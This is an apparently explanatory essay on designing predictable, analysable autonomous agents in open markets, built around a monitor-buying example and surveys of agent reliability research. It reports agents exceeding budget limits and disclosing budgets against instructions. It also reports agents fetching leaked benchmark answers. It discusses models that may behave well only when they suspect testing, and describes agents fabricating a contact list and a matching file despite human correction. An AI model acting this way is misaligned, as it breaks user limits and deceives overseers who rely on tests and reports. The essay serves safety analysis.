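# Predictability and analysability as design criteria for safe autonomous agents in open, multi-agent environments

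## What predictable and analysable mean, and why open environments strain both

Engineers can aim to make agents, meaning software or machines that act on their own, predictable and analysable. An agent is predictable to the extent that a specified observer can say in advance what it will do, will not do, or will fail at. It is analysable to the extent that people can use knowledge of how it is built to derive and check general conclusions about its behaviour, beyond the cases they have tested. Both properties matter most when the agent deals with other agents that its designer neither built nor chose, because tests then cover only a small part of what it will meet.

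Suppose a firm needs 200 computer monitors and will pay at most $180 for each. It uses a program that searches online, negotiates with sellers and places the order without asking anyone. The sellers also use programs, built by companies the firm has never heard of. According to a trade-press article, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts, and companies have yet to work out how much authority to give them.

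The firm's program is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes, chooses actions and acts to pursue a task, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent is an LLM agent if a large language model connected to tools makes the choices. The sellers' programs are the agent's counterparties, which are agents that it deals with and its designer does not control. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has observed. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for bargaining agents, represents the policy as a function π: S → A, from information states to actions. Each information state contains the offers and messages so far, the agent's private facts (such as its own price limit) and its current estimate of the other side.

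A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions during a run and the states in which it took them. For example, the agent offers $150, the seller asks $190, the agent offers $165, the seller asks $175, and the agent accepts. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "The agent never accepts a price above $180." If the agent accepts a price of $185, it violates this property, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. More generally, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The agent eventually buys the monitors" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has gone without buying them, it might still do so later.

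An agent's specification is a written, checkable statement of the safety properties it must satisfy. Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a model of the system satisfies the specification. A proof therefore applies to a description of the agent and its surroundings, and it usually needs environment assumptions, which are conditions on the world or on counterparties that must be true for the guarantee to hold. In the monitor case, one such assumption is that the quoted price is the full price.

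Telling an LLM agent its limit does not amount to any of this. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, instructed buyer agents to accept a deal only if it was within budget. The agents went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. Newer models do better. Zhang and colleagues put thirteen through 1,800 simulated negotiations each, and seven never committed what the benchmark counts as a critical violation (breaching the price limit, leaving the permitted price range or making an invalid move). The worst did so in 2.06% of negotiations, or about 37. A clean record over 1,800 negotiations is good evidence about similar negotiations, but much weaker evidence about a seller unlike any in the simulator.

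### Predictable without being analysable, and the reverse

A thermostat is both predictable and analysable, but an agent can be predictable and still hard to analyse. One example is an agent whose policy is a lookup table with a billion entries, one per situation, and no pattern among them. The agent is deterministic, and anybody who holds the table can look up its next action. It is harder to draw general conclusions about its behaviour. A computer can scan the table for a single forbidden entry, such as an acceptance above $180, but checking whether any series of orders could exceed the month's budget involves sequences of entries. If a seller has a hundred possible replies in each round, ten rounds can unfold in 10²⁰ ways, and a table without structure gives the analyst little help in grouping them. If some entries change, the analyst has to repeat the work.

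Now take an agent that picks at random between asking for a quote, waiting a minute and ending the conversation. Nobody, its designer included, can expect to guess its next action more than a third of the time. Yet one look at the list of actions establishes that it will never spend any money. (The bound is only as good as the judgement that the actions are harmless. A million requests for quotes in an hour would amount to an attack on the seller's server, so a careful designer would cap the rate as well.)

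LLM agents resemble the table more than the die. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at a setting that removes deliberate randomness, and each model kept a recognisable bargaining style across quite different kinds of counterpart. Watching one of these models bargain therefore reveals a fair amount about how it will bargain next time. But a consistent style did not guarantee that a model would keep to its limits. GLM-5.1 opened hard and conceded little where a deal was possible, yet it breached its own price limit in some negotiations where no acceptable deal existed.

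The same benchmark also included some very simple hand-written rules, which show what analysability looks like when there is plenty of it. With each new offer, the rule concedes a fixed fraction *c* of the distance that remains between its last offer *p* and its limit *L*:

p′ = p + c(L − p), with 0 < c < 1.

It follows that L − p′ = (1 − c)(L − p), so if one offer is below the limit, every later offer is too. With a limit of $180, an opening offer of $150 and *c* at 30%, the offers run $159, $165.30, $169.71 and so on, without ever reaching $180. If a check also stops the agent from accepting any price above *L*, the price limit holds whatever the seller writes.

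The rule performed poorly in negotiation, though. Where a deal was possible, the 30% version captured on average about 39% of the surplus (the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take), against 69% for the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 19% for the weakest, GPT-4o-mini. In that test, the analysable rule therefore gave up much of the surplus that the best model could capture. Much of the engineering in this field is an attempt to reduce that loss by letting the capable model negotiate and building something as simple as the one-line argument around it.

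### What an open environment adds

In an open multi-agent environment, agents of unknown design and ownership can enter and leave, and no authority governs all of them. The monitor purchase happens in such an environment, which makes it harder to predict and analyse for several reasons.

A designer "cannot possibly foresee all circumstances" (Gordon, 2000, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*). A seller might quote $175 and add a $12 handling charge after acceptance, or offer $170 on condition that the buyer signs a three-year service contract. An agent that accepts either offer follows the rule "never accept a price above $180" as written, but the firm still pays more than it intended. The proof about the conceding rule remains correct, but its assumption about prices doesn't hold in these cases.

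Counterparties also react to what an agent does. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static controllers from dynamic ones. For a lift or a thermostat, engineers can work out every possible interaction with the surroundings in advance and build a fixed controller. They cannot do this in practice for chess, so the controller has to adapt to the opponent's moves. A marketplace is closer to chess. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, sellers' agents often asked early on for the buyer's budget. Many buyers' agents revealed it despite instructions to withhold it unless necessary, and the sellers' agents then set their prices at that figure. Some buyers paid more than the listed retail price.

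Even honest signals can do damage. All thirteen models in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues captured less of the surplus when the counterpart's messages carried informative hints about its stance than when the messages were flat, and for nine of the thirteen the difference was statistically clear. Those counterparts followed fixed rules that the experimenters had written. Real sellers can revise theirs once they notice what works, and a failure rate measured against last month's sellers then says little about next month's. A proof that covers every possible message does not have this weakness, which is the main reason to want one. (Being easy to predict has its own cost here: a seller who has worked out the conceding rule need only wait.)

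The membership of an open environment also changes. Exhaustive search over several agents has to consider their states in combination. Gordon's example has two planetary rovers with two states each and a lander with three, which makes 12 joint states. Ten agents with ten states each make ten billion, and the number grows exponentially with the number of agents. In an open market, the designer does not know which agents to include. A single agent may also present itself under several identities, for instance to vouch for its own reliability, which is called a Sybil attack.

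Because of difficulties like these, Sifakis and colleagues hold that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess the overall trustworthiness of an autonomous system. Their view carries some weight, since Sifakis shared the Turing Award for helping to develop model checking, the standard method of exhaustive search. But their claim is about the system as a whole. Nobody needs a model of the sellers to prove the far smaller claim that the firm's own agent never accepts a price above $180. The claim that the agents in a market will not drift into keeping prices high together is about all of them, and there their pessimism about proof seems to me justified at present.

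### Who governs the other agents

How far analysis can reach depends heavily on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, sorts deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can inspect, monitor and change them, and trust rests on knowing where each one came from. Anthropic's *Project Deal* fits this description even though its agents bargained for different people. In December 2025, the company gave agents running on its own model $100 each to trade employees' real belongings, and they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The result is an encouraging sign of agents' ability to trade, but it reveals little about dealing with agents from outside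 the organisation, because none took part.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each organisation governs its own agents, and trust between organisations is based on the common framework. The summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's fulfilment agent. The firm would be in this tier if it bought its monitors only in a marketplace that vets sellers and requires them to follow rules.

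In an open environment, nobody governs all the agents, and counterparties distrust each other by default. The monitor purchase from unknown sellers is an example. An organisation can respond by restricting its agent to a few tools and narrow goals, or by letting it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards, an arrangement the study calls polycentric governance. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established.

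The tiers determine what an analyst can include in the model. A single governing organisation can describe every agent in it. Members of a federation can assume that agents follow the shared rules, as far as someone enforces them. In an open environment, the designer knows one agent well and has to make assumptions about everything else. Even full knowledge of each agent would not be enough, because, as the department's summary stresses, individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. The summary describes an experiment, with no outsiders involved, in which one agent invented a list of contacts and another created an empty file to match. The whole group then tried to recover the list, while humans kept telling them that it had never existed.

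Few agents were yet operating in the open tier in mid-2026. In conversations with industry, Reid and colleagues found mostly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-facing ones, and they thought it unclear what viable uses highly autonomous agents had outside a company. They describe entry into a tier as a deployment decision, which may be slightly too simple, since they also report that consumers' own agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services.

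### Earlier attempts

Engineers in real-time computing, where a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure, had to define predictability long before LLM agents existed. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) defines it as being able to show, demonstrate or prove that requirements are met, subject to any assumptions made. The paper then focuses on timing, using the example of an assembly line that can handle five items a minute. An engineer can guarantee every deadline in advance if items arrive no faster than that, but the system fails if they do. Stankovic and Ramamritham thought it was impossible to guarantee everything for a team of cooperating robots on Mars, and proposed full guarantees for critical tasks and statistical targets for the rest, such as meeting 97% of deadlines.

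They also proposed a way to handle a task too complex to analyse. If the deadline is *D* and a simple fallback action needs time *C*, the system starts the fallback no later than *D* − *C* unless the main task has finished. Only the fallback then needs a guarantee. Kirner and Puschner later found, in *Time-Predictable Computing*, that researchers had no common understanding of exactly what time-predictability meant.

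Artificial intelligence researchers came to the question through concern about harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent that is told to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable files to do it. They argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible and computationally tractable ways to make them safe, and they proposed constraints on the agent's plans as a first step. Their method assumed that the agent had complete and correct information, that its actions had fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changed the world. A marketplace violates all of these assumptions, and Weld and Etzioni end the paper by asking how to weaken them.

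Gordon took up their call for agents that learn, and wanted them to be adaptive, predictable and timely at once, with each agent's plan checked again after every change. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, called the balance between adaptability and predictability "still an outstanding issue", and quoted a 2005 roadmap for the field that had found it unresolved in theory and in practice. He added that verifying agents against a specification would not be enough, since specifications may be incomplete. For example, a requirement that a parcel "eventually" arrives is too weak if the customer needs it soon, and too strong if the only bridge is closed.

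In practice, a designer first decides what must be predictable and to whom, specifies which actions are unsafe, and states what the analysis may assume about the other agents, including any rules of conduct they share. The designer then makes the agent simple enough to analyse where safety depends on it, and proves that it meets the specification under those assumptions. While the agent runs, a runtime monitor, a component outside the agent's reasoning, checks each proposed action against the specification and can block or replace it. Someone must also estimate the residual risk, which is the probability and severity of the harm that could still occur despite the proofs and monitors. When the agent or the population around it changes, the designer must check which earlier conclusions still hold.

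## Deciding what must be predictable and measuring it

The firm that sends an agent to buy monitors can ask for several kinds of prediction about it. The most demanding kind specifies the agent's exact next action, such as offering $165 if the seller asks $175. A looser kind only rules out certain actions, such as accepting a price above $180. The firm can also ask for the distribution of outcomes over many purchases (an average price of $168, say, with one purchase in ten falling through). Or it can ask when the agent is likely to fail, for example when a quote has an extra charge in an attachment.

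Different people need different predictions. An engineer tracing a fault wants the exact next action, because a fault that won't recur on demand is hard to find. The manager who answers for the money cares most about the exclusions, and then about the distribution, which goes into the budget. Whoever supervises the agent needs to know the occasions of failure in time to take over. An honest seller wants to know that the agent will pay once it has accepted. The seller has no such need to know the agent's next offer, and the firm would lose money by revealing it. An agent can therefore be predictable to its owner and opaque to its counterparties, and a designer should write down the observer along with the thing to be predicted. (Predicting what the sellers will do is a separate problem, since the firm did not build their agents.)

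*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that foreseeing a system's full behaviour is often impractical and unnecessary. People use these systems partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. The paper proposes predicting a measurable result instead, such as success or safety, and illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average success of 62.5%. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and system B's depends on the fog. C and D depend on both, while E and F follow no simple pattern. Someone who knows the route and the weather forecast can decide when to use A or B, but can predict little about E and F beyond their average success.

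A system's validity envelope, as the paper calls it, is the set of conditions in which the system should work well enough and forecasts of its success are accurate enough. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) likewise want users to identify a reliable "safe zone" and stay inside it, because language models often fail unpredictably, even at basic common-sense reasoning. For the monitor buyer, the envelope might include sellers who quote a single all-inclusive price and exclude those who bundle a service contract.

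*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also formally defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any forecaster from a given family can achieve with a given amount of data and computing power. The measure depends on the forecaster as well as the system, since a larger model may capture a pattern that a simple formula misses. Some error may remain however much data and computing power is available. If an agent succeeds at random 70% of the time, even a forecaster who correctly says "70%" has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. An agent that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so anyone pursuing predictability should also look at performance.

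In the monitor purchase, a sensible designer would demand certainty that the agent will not agree to a price above $180, buy more than 200 units, or make any commitment beyond the purchase. The designer would measure the distribution of prices, try to get early warning of purchases likely to go wrong, and leave the agent free to choose its next offer.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that, however carefully such choices are made, unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, although people can still strive for safer AI. He presents his argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts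 the definition. Yampolskiy sees the same unpredictability on a smaller scale in game-playing programs. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would choose at each turn, only that it would try to win.

The proof is about exact prediction. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" a system's specific actions, and he grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. Establishing a safety property requires much less than exact prediction. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still be sure that it will not move a bishop straight up the board, because the rules forbid it and the arbiter would reject the move. That certainty comes from how the game is set up, so it would hold however strong the program became. Similarly, if every order must pass through a payment system that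 refuses anything above $180 a unit, the firm can rule out a more expensive order even if it cannot predict the agent's next offer.

Yampolskiy's own literature survey quotes researchers who partly anticipated this reply. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that people can at least work on excluding some possibilities. The AI theorists Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that inspecting a smarter agent's design might reveal the consequences of running it.

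The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But many individual programs can still be proved to have a given behaviour, including the conceding rule for the monitor purchase, and a designer can choose to build one of those.

Part of the argument still applies to the list of exclusions. An agent that knows facts its designers don't may reach a harmful result through actions that all look permissible, which Yampolskiy discusses as "cognitive uncontainability". The firm's guarantee is useful, but it covers only the actions the firm excluded and so falls short of complete safety. Ordinary agents can also cause harm through actions that look permissible, as with the three-year service contract.

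### Measuring consistency and confidence

A designer has to prove or enforce exclusions, but has to measure how outcomes are distributed and when failures occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers twelve metrics for this, each running from 0 to 1. They draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper uses "predictability" narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Consistency also matters for predicting what an agent will do.

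To measure outcome consistency, the experimenters run each task several times and record the fraction of runs that succeed, p̂. The task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task solved in 4 of 5 runs gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and so does a task solved in 1 of 5. Five successes or five failures give 1. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when the runs split evenly. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 leaves (2p̂ − 1)².

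Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in outcome consistency. Suppose each succeeds in 80% of its runs over ten tasks. One agent always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Its outcome consistency is 1, and its owner can keep those two tasks away from it. The other agent solves each task in 4 runs out of 5, so it scores 0.36 and its owner has no particular task to withhold.

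Five runs are rather few to measure outcome consistency. If an agent has an even chance of success on each run of a task, its score approaches 0 over many runs but averages 0.2 over five, so small samples make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the same study, explains that the team wanted to describe the runs it had observed, not estimate an underlying rate. The dashboard also notes a correction to the formula in an earlier preprint, which gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed. The preprint's outcome-consistency scores are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

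Trajectory consistency compares the steps an agent takes in different runs, and it has two versions. Suppose that in one run the buying agent searches, requests a quote, checks the total and accepts. In another, it takes the same steps but accepts before checking the total. The distributional version compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions. The frequencies here are identical, so the score is 1. The sequential version counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here two of the four steps must be substituted, so the score is 0.5. Accepting before checking the total is a serious mistake for the firm, and only the sequential version detects it.

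The remaining measures concern confidence. To measure calibration, the experimenters sort tasks into bins by the agent's stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and success rate, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties counting as half. (The formula printed in the paper counts ties as zero, but Rabanser and colleagues equate it to a standard measure that counts them as half.) Their version of the Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where success is 1 and failure is 0.

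An agent that attempts 100 purchases, succeeds in 80 and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because all its purchases fall into one bin, where its confidence equals its success rate. But its discrimination is 0.5, no better than guessing, because all 1,600 pairs of a success and a failure are ties. Its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and subtracting this from 1 gives a Brier score of 0.84. A second agent also succeeds in 80 purchases, but states 95% confidence on those and 30% on the 20 that fail.

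| | Always states 80% | States 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The second agent is worse calibrated but far more useful, because a person who reviews only the purchases on which its confidence falls below 50% will see all 20 failures and no successful purchases. With the first agent, the firm must review every purchase or choose which ones to review at random.

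Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent for a confidence figure after it has finished its task. That works for a draft report, which somebody can still reject, but it is too late for an order already placed. The firm would have to ask before the agent places the order, and the study did not measure how good the agent's confidence figures would be at that point.

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone as their overall score for predictability, but this score also rises when an agent succeeds more often. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.95, although it is no better at flagging its failures than one that always states 80%. A designer who needs early warning should measure discrimination separately.

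### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark was a set of 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service and has the agent change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and injected faults such as time-outs and server errors.

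The fault test was fairly gentle. In the published pseudocode, the test software injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. A lasting failure therefore reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which may help explain why most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults.

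The main finding is that 24 months of model development brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in overall reliability, which is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table compares the oldest model in the study with one of the newest, using scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

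| | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 63% of questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku 13%, yet GPT-5.5 had the lower outcome consistency, at 0.60 against 0.84. This is partly because a model that fails at almost everything fails consistently. The same effect makes the main finding look starker than it is. A model with 13% accuracy can score 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room at the top of the scale, and the rise from 0.70 to 0.89 on τ-bench covers almost two-thirds of what remained. GPT-5.5's low consistency on GAIA is more worrying, because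 a model that doesn't reliably answer the same questions correctly is hard to keep within an envelope.

Confidence shows a similar split, as recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration), but much less so at recognising which tasks they have failed (discrimination). On GAIA, calibration was 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.88 for GPT-5.5, while discrimination hardly differed, at 0.73 and 0.76. Across the fifteen models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration clearly improved. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but stagnated on GAIA and worsened in some of the most recent models. On the dashboard, the agent with the highest average accuracy over the two benchmarks (80.0%) had an average discrimination of only 0.54.

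All fifteen agents were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating them in the same order. Sensitivity to wording varied widely, and some models became much less accurate when the experimenters rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

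The set-up limits these results in some ways. The team used one agent framework per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge rule breaches, and did not test adversarial attacks. Newer models may also behave differently. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is evidence about agents up to spring 2026.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

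Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs its own measures as models improve. They accept that these would be pointless for an agent that always succeeds, since it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they note that the models they tested are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. How much this difference matters depends on who checks the work. They suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

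The case is stronger in open environments, because sellers adapt to what works. Higher accuracy leaves sellers fewer failures to find, but they can still look for them.

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same path may cope badly with an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can give each measure the weight that suits their purpose, or leave it out. That seems right, and the choice has to be made separately for each property of the agent's behaviour. For example, a firm that uses a negotiating agent wants the price limit to hold in every run, but it may well prefer the offers to vary so that sellers cannot learn the pattern.

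### Situations nobody has tested

Success rates and confidence scores describe an agent's behaviour on tasks like those in the test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can infer about decisions in a changed environment. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by an internal model of cause and effect, and that it chooses whatever the model says will bring the highest expected utility, meaning the best average score on whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Their Theorem 1 adds further assumptions:

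- The observer can measure the utility that the agent pursues.
- The observer has data on what follows from every available decision.
- The agent is "grounded", which means that its internal model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it.
- The observer knows what the change does: it fixes certain variables at known values and leaves the other mechanisms alone.

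An agent is weakly predictable after such a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every internal model that fits the observations makes that decision worse than some alternative. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability thus formalizes the reply to Yampolskiy, except that observations of the agent, rather than its design, rule out the decision.

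Even weak predictability can be impossible to achieve. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, whom nobody can tell apart in advance. Two of the types have blood pressure at level 1. The agent has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each blood pressure level. It then gets patients who also take a second drug, which holds everybody's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two internal models the agent might have. Each pair gives the outcome of treatment A, then B, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

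| Patient type | Blood pressure before | Outcome before (both models) | After the drug, first model | After the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Before the drug, the two models agree on every outcome, and an agent with either model prefers treatment B. After the drug, an agent with the first model still chooses B, while an agent with the second switches to A. The agent's earlier decisions can't show which model it has.

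Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In the simplest case, where the outcome is success or failure and the agent has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision *e* because decision *d* is better exactly when

P(z and success, under *d*) + P(z and failure, under *e*) > 1,

where z is the value that the change imposes, and both probabilities come from the earlier data. The reasoning considers the worst case. Patients who already had blood pressure at level z show what the agent believes about that level. For everyone else, the agent might believe anything, including that *d* would always fail and *e* would always work. The sum of the two probabilities minus 1 is therefore the lowest value that the agent's preference for *d* over *e* can take.

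For B over A, this lower bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For A over B, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer cannot exclude either treatment. Different outcomes would not have helped, since only 40% of the earlier patients had blood pressure at level 1, so the two probabilities could not have added up to more than 0.8.

The same arithmetic applies to the monitor purchase, if the firm's agent satisfies the assumptions. Suppose the agent will move to a market where every seller adds a separate handling charge. In tests with such sellers, checking the total before accepting led to a good purchase 90% of the time, and accepting at once did so 30% of the time. If 90% of the test sellers added a charge, the lower bound on the agent's preference for checking is 0.81 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.44, and the firm can rule out immediate acceptance. If only 30% did, with the same success rates,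 the bound is 0.27 + 0.21 − 1 = −0.52, and the firm can rule out neither action. The few sellers with charges might have been unusual in other ways, and the agent may hold any belief about how the rest would behave if they added one. Tests are therefore much more informative when they reproduce the conditions the agent will face.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the observed frequencies by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the bounds in the medical example loosen to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues a proxy that agrees with the intended outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to the intended outcome, both bounds fall to −1, so the observations provide no information. Evidence from several environments tightens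 the bounds, as does partial knowledge of the causal structure.

Their Theorem 3 covers a case that is common in open environments. If the agent learns that something has changed, but the nature of the change is completely unspecified, an observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour they have seen. A market that strangers can enter at any time often comes close to this case. The result is a worst case over every internal model that fits the data. Real agents may well carry their habits into new settings, as the models in the bargaining benchmark did with their negotiating styles, but an observer who relies on those habits is making an extra assumption and should state it.

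### Agents that suspect a test

The move from testing to real use is a change of circumstances that affects every agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This weakens an important source of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on oversight, including auditing models for worrying tendencies before deployment.

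An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if it behaves the same way regardless. But good behaviour in a test could also come from an agent that is careful only when it thinks somebody is watching. To apply the bound from Theorem 1, let z be the agent's belief that a purchase is real. If the agent never held that belief during the tests, both probabilities in the condition are zero and the lower bound is −1, so the tests cannot exclude any decision in real use. If it believed that half of the test purchases were real, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is still not enough to exclude any decision.

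Ordinary details of test software can reveal to an agent which benchmark it is taking. When the Princeton team audited its set-up for GAIA, it found that folder names identified the benchmark. In many cases, agents had gone straight to online copies of the answers. The team removed the name and blocked the common sites that host copies.

A firm testing its buying agent can take similar care, with realistic sellers, plausible company names and no folder called "test". It cannot be sure that it has removed every clue that the orders are tests, and a more capable agent will need fewer clues. The price limit in the payment system does not depend on what the agent believes about the order, so the firm can keep relying on it. Where the firm relies on test scores, as it does for the average price or the warnings of likely failure, it should compare them with records of real purchases as soon as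 it has some, and keep the stakes low until then.

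## Writing down which actions are unsafe

Some harms are bad enough that an agent should give up its task to avoid them, while others only need to be undone afterwards. Weld and Etzioni defined a type of condition for each. A "dont-disturb" condition overrides the agent's goal. A "restore" condition requires the agent to put things back by the time it finishes, unless that conflicts with its goal.

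Their software agent might have to free disk space under the dont-disturb condition that every file is either on the disk or on backup tape. Deleting a file that has no backup would break this condition, so the agent must copy the file to tape first or leave it alone, even if it then fails to free enough space. A restore condition might cover compressed files. An agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again, but if the only way to obey the user leaves one file uncompressed, the agent obeys.

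Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its command, and let W₁ to Wₙ be the states after each of its *n* actions. For a condition C, the definitions are roughly:

- dont-disturb(C): whatever satisfies C in W₀ still satisfies it in every later state.
- restore(C): whatever satisfies C in W₀ also satisfies it in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

The agent is therefore responsible only for damage since W₀. If C requires certain files to be private and one of them is already public when the agent starts, the agent need not fix it. Dont-disturb conditions also can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

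That holds only if the agent is the sole cause of change, which Weld and Etzioni assumed for simplicity. In a shared system, a colleague's agent may delete a file that has no backup. The file satisfied C in W₀ and no longer does, so under the definition the first agent has broken the condition without doing anything. The definition can also be too lenient. It allows the agent to delete a file that a colleague saved after the agent started, because that file was neither on tape nor on the disk in W₀. Weld and Etzioni also assumed complete information, but an agent that cannot see another department's tape archive cannot tell which deletions the condition permits.

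### Actions, states and traces

A designer can write a rule about a single action, a state of the world or a whole trace. For a customer-service agent that issues refunds and cancels reservations, examples might be:

- **Action:** no refund exceeds $100. To check this, a program needs only the proposed refund.
- **State:** the refund account never falls below zero. The program also needs the account balance.
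- **Trace:** the agent looks up a reservation before cancelling it. The program needs a record of what the agent has done so far.

Rules about single actions are the easiest to check, but like rules about the final state, they often miss what matters. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. The agent may refund the right charge in the right amount and leave the accounts correct without having checked that the charge was a duplicate, or after checking a different charge that was also for $49.99. Only a rule about the trace can distinguish these cases from ones where the agent checked the right charge before refunding it.

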